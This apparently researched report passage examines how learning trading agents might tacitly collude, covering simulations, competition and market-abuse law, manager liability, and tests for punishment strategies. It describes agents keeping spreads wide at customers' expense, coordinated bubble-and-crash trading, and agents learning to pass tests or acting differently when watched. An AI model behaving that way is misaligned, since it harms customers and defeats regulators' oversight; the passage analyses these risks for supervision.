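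Goldstein (2026), speaking at the European Central Bank's forum, described a follow-up study whose speculators are closer to Hall's agents because they plan ahead instead of only reacting to the current state. They learned to profit by pushing a price up together and then unwinding their positions together, which produced a bubble followed by something like a crash. This aggressive, coordinated trading is closer to Hall's fear that Flo would amplify shocks than to the restrained trading in the original study, and it threatens financial stability more directly.

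### Other simulations, and real markets

Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo simulated Q-learning market makers that quote prices to traders who may be better informed. According to Yang, the market makers did not undercut one another. They kept no record of past states, according to Dou and colleagues, so they could not punish a rival for a past quote. Yang treats their behaviour as another case of Q-learners avoiding risky choices, which would make it closer to over-pruning than to price triggers.

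The same caution can make a market safer. In a simulation of his own, Yang had Q-learners decide whether to attack a currency peg, an attack that succeeds only if enough speculators join. They attacked less often than theory predicts and so avoided triggering crises.

There is much less evidence from real markets. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues report a remark by Gary Gensler, who had recently chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that machines in high-frequency trading were already showing cooperative behaviour without human input, but they give no data to support it. They also cite research on German petrol stations as evidence that pricing algorithms can lead to collusion, but that is a retail market, not a financial one.

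The best-known evidence of tacit collusion in finance is a 1994 study by William Christie and Paul Schultz, which showed that human market makers on Nasdaq were avoiding quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, keeping the spread on many shares at 25 cents or more. Christie and Schultz could see the pattern in the quotes, but restraint by informed speculators would be much harder to detect, because an investigator would need to know what each trader knew and how much it would have traded under competition. Goldstein told the ECB forum that data limitations still hindered empirical work on how AI traders interact, and gave this as a reason for relying on simulations.

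## What law and supervision can do when nobody agreed to collude

Suppose the two bond dealers now leave their quoting to learning agents. The firms trained their agents separately and told them only to make money. The agents kept learning once they met in the market, and both settled on wide spreads, so each firm earns 10 per round instead of 6 at its customers' expense. Nobody at either firm intended this.

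Under current law, the two firms have probably not broken any rule against collusion. Reuters called this kind of collusion illegal in its report on Hall's warning, but Hall does not call it illegal in the text of his 2024 speech, which contains no analysis of competition law.

### Agreement and contact

The UK's Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements and concerted practices between firms that have the object or effect of restricting competition, and Article 101 of the EU treaty uses almost identical wording. Neither requires a contract. In a 1972 case about dye manufacturers, the European Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which firms knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. In a 1975 case about sugar producers, it added that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do, or to what it expects them to do, but may not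 have direct or indirect contact with them that influences their conduct or reveals its own plans.

The dealers' spreads harm competition, but an authority would struggle to prove contact or knowledge. Each agent watched the market and adapted to it, as a human dealer is allowed to do. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the court held that parallel prices prove coordination only if coordination is the only plausible explanation. Here the firms can offer another explanation, that two programs learned separately.

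A lawyer could argue that the agents' orders are a form of contact, since a burst of tight quotes shows the other agent what happens after an undercut. The wood pulp judgment also makes this argument difficult, because the court did not accept that the producers' advance price announcements to customers were unlawful in themselves. A dealer's quote is even more ordinary, because customers can trade on it.

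Firms can't escape liability by blaming the software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the firm's control, much like an employee. This makes the algorithm's conduct the firm's own, but that conduct may still be legal. Neither an employee nor an algorithm would break Article 101 by keeping spreads wide after watching a rival do the same, without any contact.

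In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a "contract, combination or conspiracy". The Supreme Court wrote in 1993 that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful", and in 2007 it ruled that a complaint must contain facts suggesting an actual agreement, beyond parallel behaviour. Human traders' phone calls and chats can provide such facts, but the two agents leave neither. After Christie and Schultz published their study of Nasdaq's missing odd-eighth quotes, the Justice Department investigated and obtained recordings of traders phoning rivals to complain about narrow spreads. Twenty-four firms settled in 1996. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined four banks more than £100 million in 2025 because their gilt traders had exchanged sensitive information, partly in private chatrooms.

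UK regulators can also act when there is no agreement. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can investigate a whole market and order changes if a feature of it harms competition, even if no firm has broken the law. The FCA can refer financial markets to the CMA. The CMA's predecessor used this power in 2014 against the three largest cement producers in Great Britain. It found that the market's structure and the producers' conduct let them coordinate, and it made one of them sell a cement plant. It also restricted the publication of cement sales data because the data helped the producers monitor one another.

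A market investigation could cover the two dealers, though it can take up to two years and leads to remedies instead of fines. The cement remedy would also be awkward to copy, because investors need to see past prices too. Hiding those prices from the agents did end collusion in Dou and colleagues' quiet market.

### When firms share a supplier

If both dealers buy their agent from one supplier, and the supplier uses each dealer's confidential positions to recommend quotes to the other, the supplier provides the contact between them that was missing.

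The US Justice Department made this kind of argument against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department's 2024 complaint alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data on their leases, knowing that the software would use it to recommend rents to their rivals. Under the settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competing landlords' private data when recommending rents, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old.

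Competitors do not break US antitrust law just by sharing a supplier. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for several Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs did not claim on appeal that the hotels had agreed with one another or that the software pooled their confidential data, and the court held that the separate licences did not restrain trade.

A California law in force since January 2026 goes somewhat further. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices. It prohibits both using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy and coercing others into adopting its prices. But two agents built separately are not a common algorithm, and their owners have neither conspired nor coerced anyone.

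Shared suppliers are common in finance. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times, gives further figures from the October survey by the Bank and the FCA. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth. Renting computing power from the same company does not pool firms' trading data, so these figures are stronger evidence that firms' agents may become similar than that unlawful contact is taking place. But they suggest that many firms could not easily tell whether a supplier was using their data to advise a rival.

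### Market manipulation and the rules on algorithms

Hall mentioned market abuse rules only when discussing the amplification of shocks. The UK Market Abuse Regulation suits that danger better than wide spreads. It prohibits orders that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and orders that hold a price at an abnormal or artificial level. The FCA need not prove intent in a civil case, which matters when the trader is a machine.

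An agent that sold heavily to start a panic could easily fall under these rules. The two dealers' quotes mislead nobody, because each is a real offer at which a customer can trade. An investigator could call the spread artificial, but would have to show what it would have been under competition. The regulation gives an example closer to the dealers' case, in which people "acting in collaboration" secure a dominant position over supply or demand and so fix prices, but showing collaboration again raises the problem of proving contact.

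The UK's rules on algorithmic trading, inherited from the EU, apply to a firm whether or not it has agreed anything with its rivals. Before a firm deploys an algorithm, it must test that the algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner or contribute to disorderly trading. Afterwards it must monitor trading in real time, watch for manipulation and be able to cancel all its orders at once. The dealers' wide spreads are unintended, but each firm could reply that its agent made money within its risk limits, as the firm meant it to.

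One of the inherited rules limits spreads directly. A firm that uses an algorithm to make markets on a trading venue must sign an agreement with the venue and post quotes at competitive prices, meaning within a maximum spread the venue sets. If that maximum is lower than the two dealers' wide spread, they have to narrow their spread, whatever the cause. But the venue must set the maximum high enough to allow for volatile days, and many bonds trade directly between dealers and customers, outside any such agreement.

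### The trading manager

On liability, Hall says that "the buck stops with the manager". A manager who deploys a complex model has chosen it over a simpler one, and Hall holds the manager responsible if the difference between the two causes harm. He also rejects the excuse that the model behaved differently from a simplified explanation of it, since one explanation can fit several subtly different models.

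Hall says the manager "will be held responsible" for algorithms whose behaviour is harmful and non-compliant. The dealers' agents may be harmful and still comply, so his statement may not cover them. UK law has a similar gap. Under the regime for senior managers in finance, the FCA can act against a manager if the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. If the firm broke no rule, the FCA cannot use this duty to act against the manager.

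A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their business is controlled effectively, and it applies even if the firm has committed no other breach. This rule is probably the most direct way to hold a head of trading accountable for never checking how the agent reacts to rivals. It is less clear how much checking is reasonable. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee urged the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how accountability works when AI causes harm.

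In her Sintra speech, Breeden doubted that firms could realistically keep a human in the loop for every action an agent takes, and said that more sophisticated accountability frameworks may be needed. She also said that a human must be responsible for the models, according to a Hong Kong news report, now財經's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*. The two remarks are compatible because a manager can answer for an agent without approving each order, although the manager then needs some other way to learn what it is doing.

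### Finding out whether the agents punish

Each firm sees its own agent's orders and the market's prices, but not its rival's program. It also has little reason to investigate an agent that is making money. The FCA can see more because it can require firms to describe their algorithms and obtain order records. But wide spreads can have innocent causes. Dealers quote wider when prices are volatile, when holding bonds is expensive or when they suspect that customers know more than they do. Two agents might also have learned separately to be too cautious, as in Dou and colleagues' noisy market.

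A forced undercut, as in Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiment, helps to separate these explanations. A tester would run copies of both agents in a simulator until their quotes settled, force one to quote tight for a single round, then release it and watch how the other responds. In the dealers' game, the undercutter gains 5 in that round. If the rival ignores the undercut, the undercutter keeps that gain. Each further round in which both quote tight before returning to wide spreads costs the undercutter 4, so one such round leaves it 1 ahead and two leave it 3 behind. A short price war followed by a return to wide spreads therefore suggests punishment, whereas under ordinary competition both would keep quoting tight.

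Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results show why this isn't enough. Most of their agents cut prices even when a rival raised its own, so the tester should also force one agent to quote an even wider spread and see whether the other still narrows its spread. The tester should try longer undercuts too, since those were the profitable ones. In markets where agents see only prices, the tester can add a random price shock, as Dou and colleagues did.

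A positive result would not prove a concerted practice, because it is evidence of how the agents behave, not of contact between the firms. But a manager who has read the result and leaves the agent running can no longer say that the wide spreads were a surprise, and the FCA could reasonably ask what steps the manager took.

The agent may also learn to pass the test, as Hall feared, even without scheming. If a firm penalises its agent whenever the agent's spread matches the rival's, training will favour any profitable strategy that avoids an exact match, such as quoting slightly wider than the rival on some days and slightly tighter on others. More capable models may also recognise when they are being tested. now財經 reports that Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching.

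### Hall's safeguards applied to collusion

Hall proposed his safeguards mainly to guard against erratic trading and amplified shocks. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector* describes a talk in which he spoke of the need to successfully apply the existing rules for humans to AI trading agents. His safeguards differ a good deal in what they could do about the two dealers.

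Hall wants firms to test deep trading agents in sandboxes, which are simulated markets that contain other agents. A sandbox is the right place to test what happens when one agent is forced to undercut the others, but the result depends on which other agents are in it. A firm that tests its agent against copies of itself may see more collusion than the market would produce, because agents trained together coordinate much better than agents trained separately. If it uses simple scripted rivals, it may see none. A realistic test would use the actual rival's agent, but two competitors who swapped trading programs to run it might create the contact that competition law prohibits. A regulator could instead run the test for both firms.

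Stop-loss limits would do almost nothing to prevent the collusion, because they halt an agent that loses too much money, and the dealers' agents make steady profits. A kill switch could end the collusion once somebody had detected it, but it would also remove both dealers' quotes, and a customer who needs to sell a bond that day is better off with a wide spread than with no quote.

Hall was cautiously optimistic about training agents on the rulebook. He cited a 2022 paper in which the AI company Anthropic trained a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to a written "constitution". Regulators or trading venues could require similar training on their rules for an agent like Flo. Hall was unsure that a mandate was necessary, since managers must already make their algorithms comply. He expected each firm to tailor the training to its own model and keep repeating it so that the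 agent did not forget the rules.

That method was designed for a model that can read text, so someone would need to translate the rules into penalties for a network trained only on prices and orders. The more basic problem is that the rulebook lets a dealer adapt independently to its rivals, so an agent could follow every rule and still quote wide spreads.

Breeden has suggested exploring whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. Including them would close this gap. In the dealers' game, the designers could subtract a penalty from an agent's reward each time it quotes wide. If the penalty is above 4, the agents get less reward from both quoting wide than from competing. But a firm would earn 4 less in real profit per round than under collusion, so it would be unlikely to adopt the penalty voluntarily. A fixed penalty would also discourage dealers from quoting in a volatile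 market, where wide spreads are justified, and so could reduce liquidity when it is most needed.

Hall's stress-testing proposals are the most useful here. He wants testers to search for inputs that make an agent behave badly, to study how it reacts as well as whether it stays solvent, and to repeat the tests in case forgetting or opponent shaping has changed the agent. He was thinking of agents with hidden incentives to amplify shocks, but testers could look for collusion in the same way, using a rival's undercutting as the stress instead of a market crash.

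Hall also favoured leaving the trading itself to simpler algorithms, as he understood firms already did. An inspector can read a simple algorithm and see whether it contains a rule for punishing rivals, and an algorithm that doesn't learn can't develop one while trading. The firm gives up any extra profit a learning agent would have earned, lawful or not.

### What the authorities are studying

In its January 2026 report, the Treasury Committee accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. Breeden (2026) rejected this description of the Bank in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. In her letter, dated 1 April, she listed a regular survey of firms, a consortium with industry whose work covers trading and contagion in markets, and discussions with bank risk officers. The FPC had also asked the Bank and the FCA for further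 work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

The committee wanted stress tests designed for AI. Breeden agreed that stress testing was valuable and pointed to Hall's evidence to the MPs on the subject. She described scenario analysis of how AI might affect the economy and core markets, and separate simulations of the conditions under which trading agents might herd. Her letter does not mention collusion. Bruce (2026) reported the same focus on herding in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, was pleased that the Bank was acting "to some extent" and mostly criticised the Treasury, which had not yet used its powers over major AI and cloud suppliers.

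By June, Breeden was asking both whether firms could use AI models well and whether the financial system could "observe and contain" the behaviour those models produce. She raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a meltdown. She was again concerned that agents would respond in the same way to the same triggers. A market-wide switch would not detect two dealers quietly overcharging in a calm market.

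The simulations she described are Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) runs with the Bank and the Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), researchers will compare how language models allocate money with how managers that follow fixed rules do, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated.

Copies of Val would sell together even without colluding, so correlated decisions are not evidence of collusion. To study collusion, the researchers would have to change one agent's behaviour and see whether the others respond. They could add such a test, since BIS intends the simulator for reuse in later work. Agents that set spreads would suit the test better than portfolio managers.

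In an April 2025 paper on AI, the FPC noted that trading models might facilitate collusion without their human managers intending it or being aware of it. The summary of the Bank of England's November 2026 report does not mention collusion. Business Quarter reports that the committee considered agents that respond to similar information or interact across firms, and warned that they could put pressure on liquidity even if each one pursued its intended objective. The two dealers' agents also pursue their intended objectives, but the committee's warning concerns rapid movement of deposits and investments, not high profits.

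The authorities probably have some time. According to 凤凰网, fewer than a tenth of surveyed firms expected agents to execute trades within the next year, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself. But only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and they reported on themselves. According to Commons, Hall told MPs that if the Bank did find a problem, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators. The two dealers might not know about the problem until the Bank told them.
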